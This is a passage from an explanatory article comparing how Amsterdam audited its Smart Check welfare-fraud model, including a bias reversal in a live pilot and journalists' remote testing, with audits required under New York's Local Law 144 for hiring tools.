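Stopping the model also didn't remove the bias from the city's decisions. The work went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on that problem.

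### Data, access and consequences compared

Amsterdam collected evidence that New York doesn't require. Audits under Local Law 144 must count who passed, but nobody has to check whether the rejected applicants were suitable. Amsterdam had staff re-examine the flagged cases so that it could measure wrong decisions, although the results depended on the staff's judgement. It also tested the reweighted model again in a live pilot, where the bias reversed. Under New York's rule, an audit of that model before the pilot would have remained valid for a year, long enough to cover the whole pilot.

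Outsiders also learned far more in Amsterdam than in New York, where applicants get a summary table that they may not be able to find. Amsterdam gave journalists the model, its code and its documentation. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and returned totals. The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting.

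This arrangement required trust, because the city could have returned false numbers, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that it had. The city also couldn't recreate its original split between training and test data, and some results differed from its earlier bias report. An auditee can prevent this by saving a fixed copy of the data and the split with each version of the model.

Amsterdam's public Algorithm Register contains an outdated claim about the model. The *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That claim is based on tests done before the pilot.

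The two cities differed most in what followed a bad result. Smart Check's developers knew that Amsterdam would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the bias, and a politician had to defend the results to the council. In New York, the department's example of a compliant audit includes an impact ratio of 0.33, and an employer with that result could publish it and keep using the tool. Amsterdam, however, was willing to be audited and had only one system to test. New York's law has to regulate thousands of employers, many of which would rather not know whether their tools are biased. Better tests would achieve little there as long as employers can decide that the law doesn't apply to them.
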